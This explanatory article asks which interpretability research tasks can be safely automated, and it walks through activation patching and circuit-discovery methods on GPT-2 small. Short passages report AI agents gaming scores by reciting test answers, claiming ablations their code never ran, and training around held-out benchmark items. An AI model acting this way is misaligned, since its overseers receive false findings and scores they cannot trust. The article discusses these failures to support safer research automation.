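# Which Interpretability Research Tasks Can Be Automated Safely

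## What interpretability researchers do, and what makes a task safe to automate

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers design the training procedure for a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and any rules the network follows are somewhere in those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Behavioural testing only compares the network's inputs with its outputs.

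The work is slow, and many researchers would like AI systems to do more of it. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called this work a "dream problem" for research agents, which are language models that plan steps, call tools and act on the results without a person directing each step. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many of the claims by intervening on the model. Tan also thought that by 2025 agents could already run the experiments, and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting what they reported. Reviewing and trusting the results is much harder for some tasks than for others.

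### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest probability is the model's top prediction for the next token.

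Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions: at each token it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies in a mixture of what those positions hold, mostly from wherever the weight is high. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. Both add their output to the running list of numbers and leave the old contents in place. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list at some position after layer $\ell-1$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

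$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + (\text{output of the heads in layer } \ell) + (\text{output of the MLP in layer } \ell).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. Transformers are convenient to study largely because the stream is a sum, so researchers can remove or replace one contribution and see how the output changes.

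An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A component is a part of the network that researchers can study separately, such as one head or one MLP.

### A running example: who gets the drink?

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (the one who receives something), so researchers call this behaviour indirect object identification, or IOI.

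To measure it, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They recorded the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 (odds of roughly 35 to 1), and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

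Wang and colleagues then traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. This circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and its core works in three steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. At the end of the sentence, other heads use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to John. Those later heads, called Name Mover Heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

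Researchers still use IOI as a test case. One reason, given in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), is that the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score.

### The order of work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as decomposition, then description, then validation, and gives a five-step version for circuits. A project like the one on IOI can be divided slightly more finely, into six tasks.

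1. Choose a behaviour. Someone has to decide that IOI is worth explaining, write the sentences and pick the measure. Sharkey and colleagues warn of "streetlight interpretability" here: researchers have deliberately picked behaviours that are simple to define and study, and attempts on arbitrary ones have gone less well.
2. Split the model into parts. Wang and colleagues used attention heads, which the architecture supplies for free. But single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now work with features, which are directions in a network's activations, each meant to stand for one concept or pattern. A common way to get them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.
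3. Find the parts that matter. Which of the 144 heads carry IOI? The standard tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the effect on the output.
4. Test them. An ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit and found that what remained kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this property faithfulness: how closely a circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's output.
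5. Describe them. "Name Mover" is a hypothesis about what a head does, based on where it attends and what it writes. A person or a language model has to come up with the words.
6. Judge what the description says about the model as a whole. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well ought to confuse it. It does. With an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, the model prefers the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the extra sentence is about John. On the other hand, the account leaves the MLPs almost entirely unexplained, and a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, turned up heads that did not fit the pattern.

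In practice, researchers repeat the describing and testing steps several times. Sharkey and colleagues point out that published papers rarely show the earlier rounds, only the final description. Some projects also work in reverse, starting from a human concept and looking for the part of the network that corresponds to it.

Most of the safety interest is in the sixth task, which also has the least evidence. Barez and colleagues stress that an explanation can capture a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Missing them hardly matters for a sentence about a drink, but it matters a good deal if the question is whether a model that behaves well in tests would deceive its users elsewhere.

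### Checkable, narrow and low in autonomy

A task is checkable if a quick test exposes a wrong answer. If a program identifies a certain head as contributing to IOI, anyone can check this without trusting the program, by ablating the head on a few hundred fresh sentences and seeing whether the logit difference falls. Wang and colleagues also found a few heads that write against the right answer, and speculated that these might help the model hedge, so that its mistakes incur less loss in training. The opposing effect is just as easy to check, but the hedging explanation is much harder because it concerns why the heads exist. Someone would have to design new experiments and then argue about what the results meant.

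The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, similarly sorts research by how easy it is to evaluate. "Number-go-up" tasks are the easiest, followed by work that resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is the hardest because the main check on it is humans thinking about it, which he considers comparatively weak. The six tasks above cover most of this range.

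A task is narrow if it needs little knowledge of the world outside the network. A program with no knowledge of English can rank 144 heads by their effect on a logit, because the ranking is arithmetic, but labeling one of those heads a name mover requires knowing what a name is. Tasks that cover more varied material require more knowledge. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best matched a concept such as Portuguese, tax filing or clinical symptom reports. Narrowness matters for safety because a narrow task can go to a narrow system, meaning an algorithm or trained model that does one kind of task and little else. A broad task seems to need a general model, such as a frontier language model, which can do much more than the task requires.

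A system is more autonomous the more steps it takes before a person or a reliable test checks the result. A script that ablates each head in turn and prints 144 numbers has almost no autonomy. An off-the-shelf coding agent can have far more. Chenhao Tan observed that one can tell such an agent to find a circuit in a model, and it will. The agent picks the sentences, writes the code, chooses the ablation, reads the output and writes the report. A mistake at any step carries into all the later ones, and the person who checks the result may see only the report.

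These properties come in degrees and do not always occur together. Naming a single feature is a broad task, but it can take one step. Improving SAE training is fairly narrow and can be measured numerically, but an agent might make hundreds of edits before anyone checks them.

### Having a score is not enough

A task's score may be only loosely related to what researchers want, so having a score isn't enough to make a task checkable.

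A machine-checked proof that a model answers at least 90% of some set of inputs correctly would give a score closely tied to its aim. If the aim is the guarantee itself, the percentage can't rise unless the guarantee improves, because a sound checker rejects false proofs. Faithfulness is less closely tied to its aim of finding the components the model actually uses, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output while leaving some of them out.

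A loose score may be good enough until an optimiser is applied to it. An optimiser is anything that tries many options and keeps those that score well. For example, *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to design statistical models for tables of data. The goal was to design models that predict well and whose printed description another language model can understand. The score for understanding was the share of test questions, such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input, that this other language model answered correctly from the description alone. The agents edited the code, saw the score and edited again, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. They were instructed not to simply write the answers to the tests.

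Singh and colleagues used 43 of their 200 questions for development and kept the other 157 as a held-out test, which played no part in finding or choosing the designs. Most designs generalised, so the development score was still useful, but some that scored high on the development questions did substantially worse on the held-out ones. When the researchers read the designs that did worse, they often found answers to the development questions recited in the description. The score had no obvious flaw as a measure of ordinary models, because the printed formula of a linear regression would not normally contain answers to test questions. The weakness mattered only once agents were searching for high scores. Singh and colleagues suggest that future versions let agents reach the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and expected answers.

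### How automation can be unsafe

The most obvious danger is that people accept wrong findings. Chenhao Tan's group, which is building an agent to review the work of interpretability agents, found cases where an agent claimed to have run ablations but its code showed otherwise. In one IOI-style project, the "validation" only checked whether a component appeared in a list the agent already had, without running any experiment on the model. Comparing an agent's findings with published ones is a limited check. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that a language model may reproduce published explanations from memory or by informed guessing, and that the published explanations themselves contain errors. For example, one head that earlier work had labelled as attending to the previous token gave that token its highest attention in only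 42% of 150 texts. None of these failures requires sabotage, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect systematic, undetected errors even from agents that aren't trying to deceive.

Gamed scores are worse in one respect, because the bad result does well on the check that should have caught it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes how the team behind PostTrainBench, a benchmark for AI research agents, had to re-audit its leaderboard. Agents had submitted models that were already tuned to follow instructions instead of the base model they were supposed to start from. They had also built training data around held-out test items, which only work as a check if agents can't access them.

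When a language model writes the descriptions or acts as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output), its biases and any hidden aims can also affect the result. A program that ranks attention heads can have bugs, but it has no hidden aims. Barez and colleagues note that researchers who train one model to explain another's activations typically start from a copy of the target model, because this usually works better. That is awkward if they are studying the target because they don't trust it.

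An agent with more access than its task needs can also do harm unrelated to its findings. An agent that studies a model's internals might hold a copy of the weights, run arbitrary code and use the internet, but many tasks need very little of this. In SAEScientist-Bench, the agent gets a workspace and an interface that accepts up to 64 texts per request and returns feature activations and ranks. It has no access to external networks or the evaluation texts. Even so, the best agent found features that separated the target concept from similar material almost as well as the experts' choices did, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against 98.9. Agents were much weaker at finding features that change what the model writes, scoring 31.5 at best against the experts' 57.8, and Tan, He and colleagues report that the agents often misread the measurements they had.

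## Testing a claim by intervening on the model

Wang and colleagues claim that certain heads in GPT-2 small pass on a signal about the repeated name, and that this signal keeps later heads from copying that name. Observing the heads can't establish this, because a head may carry a signal that no later part of the model uses. Researchers get better evidence by intervening: they change a head's output and check whether the model's answer changes as it should if the claim is true.

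### One patch, step by step

The steps below follow Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

1. State the claim so that it predicts something. Here the claim is that one particular head passes on which name is the repeated one. If so, changing only this head's output should change the model's answer.
2. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest and in little else. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The altered prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right answer becomes "John".
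3. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
4. Run the model on the altered prompt twice, once normally and once with the saved value in place of the head's own output. In the second run, all later layers work from the replaced value.
5. Measure the logit difference, Mary minus John, in all three runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the altered prompt and 2 after patching. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

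$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{altered}}{\text{clean}-\text{altered}}=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=75\%.$$

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales its results this way, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. The model computed the head's saved value from clean versions of everything earlier, so the 75% includes the contributions of earlier components, not just the head's own. The percentages for different heads therefore needn't add up to 100%.

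Copying an activation from the clean run into the altered one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies from the altered run into the clean one and tests whether the activation is necessary. An automated sweep in only one direction can miss components. If the answer requires both A and B, denoising either one alone won't restore it, although noising either one ruins it. If A or B is enough, noising either one alone has no effect, and only denoising shows that each can restore the answer.

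### Choosing the prompts, the replacement and the measure

A patch only picks up what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that deal with the person, but not those that only register that the answer is a country. For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda list several alterations, which trace different things. Applied to the running example, they include:

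| Names in the sentence | Right answer | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (clean) | Mary | |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | Anything that depends on the names |

The choice of which names to change affects which heads patching identifies. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with the other name, patching heads one at a time identified only one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method identified all three.

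Researchers also have to choose the replacement value. Zero is the simplest because it requires no second prompt, but it has no special meaning for an activation. Zeroing a head that outputs much the same thing on every input could make the head look important merely because later layers rely on that constant. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset keeps the constant part and removes what varies, although no real input may produce that average. A resampled value comes from a real run on another prompt, as in the example above. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend resampling because it controls for everything the two prompts share and tends to keep activations closer to their normal range.

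Some earlier work instead added random noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise disrupted more than the information it was meant to remove. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles, while adding noise made the heads split their attention 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring the heads that steer the Name Movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

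Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most as a measure of a patch's effect. Each component adds to the residual stream, so its contribution to the logit difference is roughly additive too, and a head that boosts all names equally doesn't affect it. But a patch that simply damages the model can look like a partial success, because it lowers the wrong name's logit.

Probability is easier to grasp but distorts effect sizes. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's altered runs, the original answer's probability averaged only 0.03, which left so little room for a decrease that they missed one of the two heads that lower the right answer's logit.

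KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P)=\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It penalises deviations in either direction, so helpful and harmful components can't cancel out unnoticed, but it also registers changes that have nothing to do with the names.

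Finally, researchers can patch a component or a path. Patching a component changes the input to everything after it, while patching a path changes the input to only one chosen target. Path patching can therefore show whether a component affects the output directly. For example, head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case. However, testing paths can take many more tests than testing components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

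### Testing what a component represents

A successful patch shows that a head matters to the answer, but not what its output represents. Interchange interventions test what the output represents. They are activation patches whose predicted effect comes from a small program that is supposed to describe the network, with each variable in the program corresponding to some part of the network.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives such a program for IOI. The program checks whether the repeated name was the first one mentioned, then outputs the other name. For example, the base prompt might be "Mary and John … John" and the source prompt "Alice and Bob … Alice". The repeated name comes first in the source, so copying that variable into the base makes the program output the base's second name, "John". If the variable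 has been matched to the right activations, copying those activations from the source to the base should make the network answer "John" too. This prediction is demanding because "John" is not the correct answer to either prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network's output matches the program's.

The variable may not be in any one head or neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a direction in the activations, adjusting it until swaps along it produce the predicted answers. Each swap replaces only the part of the activation along that direction. Wu and colleagues reached 70% accuracy using one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0). Single heads in that layer gave 0%, and the two that Wang and colleagues had identified there gave less than 20% together, so the information seems to be spread over more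 heads than the original account suggested.

The same kind of test can compare two explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using sets of common and rare tokens. The internal representations were interchangeable between common and rare tokens. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the computations differed, although the circuits had different connections, which might suggest different mechanisms.

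Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests a whole hypothesis at once. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If this explanation is complete, the model should still answer "Prize" when the head's contribution comes from any other text with "Nobel" in that place, the "Peace" input comes from any other text with "Peace", and everything else comes from random text. Researchers make all these replacements together and check the model's answer. A vague hypothesis passes more easily because it permits fewer replacements, and the hypothesis that everything matters passes trivially because it permits none.

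### Backup components and unnatural activations

All these tests assume that the rest of the network behaves as it did before the intervention, but sometimes it compensates. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads, which they called backups, took over much of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same pattern for whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training and might have explained the redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% compensation from that work. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. The head's effect would usually still be visible, but a program with a fixed threshold could discard the head.

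"Backup" may be the wrong description, though. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair in IOI comes from counterweights, heads that already oppose the main ones when the model runs normally. Ablating the main heads leaves the counterweights less to oppose, so their opposing effect shrinks and the loss from the ablation looks smaller. The ablation result is the same under either account, so it can't distinguish between them.

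Interventions can also produce activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and DAS, shift activations away from natural ones.

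Such a shift is harmless to a claim about behaviour if later layers ignore it, but if it activates a pathway that plays no part in normal runs, the output may confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason. In one DAS experiment, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations, which reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They present this as a first step, not a general solution.

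### The dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a learned direction can exploit such a pathway. Its toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. On real inputs, the output comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

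We now swap along the direction halfway between the first two directions, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2+1=5$. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, so the test fully succeeds, even though the third hidden value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for a direction encoding the position of the names in the layer-8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution. Swapping along the learned direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. Without the direction's disconnected part, the cut was 13.5%, and replacing the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. These results came from new names, objects and sentence templates,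 so testing on held-out data did not expose the problem. In the residual stream, the learned direction kept nearly all its effect without the disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues accepted it as faithful to the model's computation.

Wu and colleagues object to the word "illusion". Their best argument uses the toy network. The third hidden value is obviously the correct answer, but the direction $(0,0,1)$ also has a part that doesn't affect the output. With that part removed, the same swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction fails the test too. They add that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They also object that a second experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. If better evidence of such pathways turned up, they would call it a discovery about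 the network. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the low percentage by arguing that several components share the IOI signal, so one that shifts the log-odds by half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The toy calculation is correct, so removing the disconnected part can't serve as an automatic detector of illusions. The practical warning still holds, though, and later evidence supports a version of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS directions with patches of the entire state at the same site. In six small models, the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than the full patch at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposite effect. In one of the paper's examples,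 the whole has an effect of 1, the best direction 1.207 and the remainder −0.207.

Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to every learned one, which takes a few extra runs per pair of prompts. If patching the whole state at a site has no effect, success with a learned direction there is not evidence that the network uses that site. They don't claim to settle whether such an effect is an illusion or a latent structure. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted had a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%.

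### What a machine can settle

Once someone has chosen the claim, the prompts, the replacement and the measure, a program can test whether the predicted effect occurs. It can test every head in both directions, with several replacements, and add the whole-state comparison wherever it has learned a direction.

A program can't determine in this way whether the prediction and the prompts were the right ones. Sharkey and colleagues note that when a prediction fails, either the division into parts or the description of a part may need revising, and the number doesn't show which. A successful prediction can be just as ambiguous. In the example with the invented 75%, the altered prompt changed both which name was repeated and where that name had first appeared, so the head might pass on either "the repeated name is John" or "the repeated name came second".

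A different pair of prompts can distinguish the two explanations. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John, but it now appears first. Copying the head's output from this prompt into the clean run should change little if the head passes on the name, and should push the answer towards "John" if it passes on the position. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of this kind. A program can run the second test as easily as the first, but a person, or an agent that designs its own experiments, has to notice that the first test's result fits both explanations.

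## Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through many rounds of patching. Most rounds repeat the same steps of cutting a connection, running the model, and comparing the output. A program can do this once researchers tell it exactly what to search, which they do by describing the model as a graph.

The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the model's input and output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream. Cutting an edge means replacing its value in a clean run with its value from the altered prompt. The uncut edges form the circuit, which should be small but still faithful.

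*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The count includes the edges of the MLPs, the input and the output, and it treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key set the attention weights, and the value supplies what the head copies. A circuit can include or leave out each edge, so there are $2^{32,491}$ possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Nobody can try them all, and testing each edge once could miss edges that can stand in for each other.

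A much smaller graph can show how the search methods work. Suppose a model has an input I, a head A, a later head B and an output O. Its graph has six edges: I→A, I→B, I→O, A→B, A→O and B→O. There are therefore 64 possible circuits.

### ACDC: cut an edge and see what happens

Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it cuts one incoming edge, runs the model and computes the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, the cut is permanent. Otherwise ACDC restores the edge. Here is a run on the small graph, with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.1:

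| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence after cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B→O | 0 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A→O | 0 | 0.02 | Cut |
| I→O | 0.02 | 0.03 | Cut |
| A→B | 0.03 | 0.75 | Keep |
| I→B | 0.03 | 0.08 | Cut |
| I→A | 0.08 | 0.95 | Keep |

The resulting circuit is the chain I→A→B→O. The threshold applies to each cut separately, so small losses can add up over thousands of edges.

One of Conmy and colleagues' tests used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on IOI, where it missed the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Cutting those heads raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep the logit difference high discards them. When ACDC used KL divergence instead, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

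Repeated runs can also produce different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on each type of input and got circuits that had different edges but performed the same function. They suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects together. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimated change in the metric $m$ is

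$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input of } v)},$$

where $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $a'_u$ its output on the altered one. The gradient on the right is the rate at which the metric changes when the input of $v$ changes slightly. If the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, EAP predicts that cutting the edge will lower the metric by 1. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, supplies all the gradients. The program then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.

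The estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. On two of three tasks, EAP still matched the human-found circuits more closely than ACDC did. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP first to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes around the clean prompt, so it can badly misestimate the effect of cutting an edge. Suppose the metric equals an activation $z$ until $z$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. If $z=2$ on the clean prompt and $z=0$ on the altered prompt, cutting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

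Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients. It blends the numbers that represent the two prompts' tokens in several proportions, computes the gradient at each one and averages the gradients. In the example, if $z$ changes in proportion to the blend, its values at five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is $(0-2)\times0.4=-0.8$, compared with a true effect of −1.

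Averaging also allows EAP-IG to use KL divergence as its metric. EAP can't, because the divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge-SP (edge-wise subnetwork probing) treats the choice of edges as something to train. It adapts a 2021 method for finding parts of a network by giving each edge a mask $z$ between 0 and 1. The input of node $v$ becomes

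$$\sum_u \big[z_{uv}\,a_u+(1-z_{uv})\,a'_u\big],$$

so a mask of 1 leaves the edge alone, 0 cuts it and 0.5 mixes the two values equally. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the masks to reduce the divergence from the full model's output plus a penalty for every mask above zero.

Masks that settled at 0.5 would leave it unclear which edges belong to the circuit. Subnetwork probing therefore draws them from a distribution that favours exact zeros and ones, which *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) writes out as

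$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\theta\right)\right),\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\,1.2s-0.1)).$$

Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\theta$ is the number that training adjusts for that edge, $\beta$ is a fixed constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Any $s$ below about 0.08 gives a mask of exactly 0, and any $s$ above about 0.92 gives exactly 1. After training, the program rounds any masks still between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the masks together, so it can account for edges that matter only in combination.

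### What each method costs

For one batch of prompt pairs, ACDC needs one run on the clean prompts, one on the altered prompts, and one for every edge. EAP-IG needs one run on the altered prompts, plus a forward and backward pass at each step. The last step uses the clean prompts, so they need no separate run.

| Method | Six-edge graph | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible circuit | 64 forward | $2^{32,491}$ forward |
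| ACDC | 8 forward | Up to 32,493 forward |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | The same |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | The same |
| Edge-SP, if training takes 1,000 steps | About 1,000 of each | The same, for the same number of steps |

With six edges, EAP-IG needs no fewer runs than ACDC, but the number it needs doesn't grow with the number of edges. Once ACDC has removed all of a node's outgoing edges, it can skip the edges into that node, so it usually needs fewer runs than the maximum.

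In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) compared the speed of ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, their own method, which learns edge masks. On 200 IOI sentences, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges, ACDC took more than five hours, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and EAP 21 seconds. EAP was the fastest, but its circuit diverged most from the full model, with a divergence of 3.47, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 0.25 for Edge Pruning. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

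### MIB and the methods since 2025

All these methods date from before 2025, and their inventors tested them on different tasks with different scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them under the same conditions. Its circuit track uses four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B (B stands for billion parameters). Each prompt comes with a fixed altered version, and a public leaderboard scores submissions on a private test set. For IOI, that set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

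The benchmark measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, so a method can't score well just by choosing a convenient size. It uses two scores. The first is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The second measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, including the effects of components that hurt the model's performance, so 0 is best.

EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its distance was 0.02, against 0.15 for EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. Surprisingly, EAP-IG also beat exact patching of every edge, which it only approximates and which had a distance of 0.49 on the same task. Mueller and colleagues note that exact patching tests each edge in isolation, and that they ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow.

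Later entries improved on EAP-IG mostly by combining or filtering its scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of learned masks, and generally did best at finding circuits that favour the right answer. Another team removed edges whose effect changed sign between samples. It achieved some of the smallest distances from the full model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for EAP. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner and did not compare running times.

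EAP-IG is still the usual starting point. It is the recommended default among the 13 algorithms in CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe. Several newer variants haven't clearly beaten it:

- EAP-GP replaces the straight path between the two prompts with one that adapts to the model, at roughly twice the cost. When *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared the two on IOI in a normally trained model, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP.
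- CEAP gives more consistent circuits from one sample of prompts to another, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found no reliable gain in faithfulness.
- PEAP separates the token positions, so that it can trace information from one word to another, as Barez and colleagues describe.

Most of these rankings depend on faithfulness scores, which can be higher for the worse of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs of equal-sized circuits from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP.

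### Training a system to do the search

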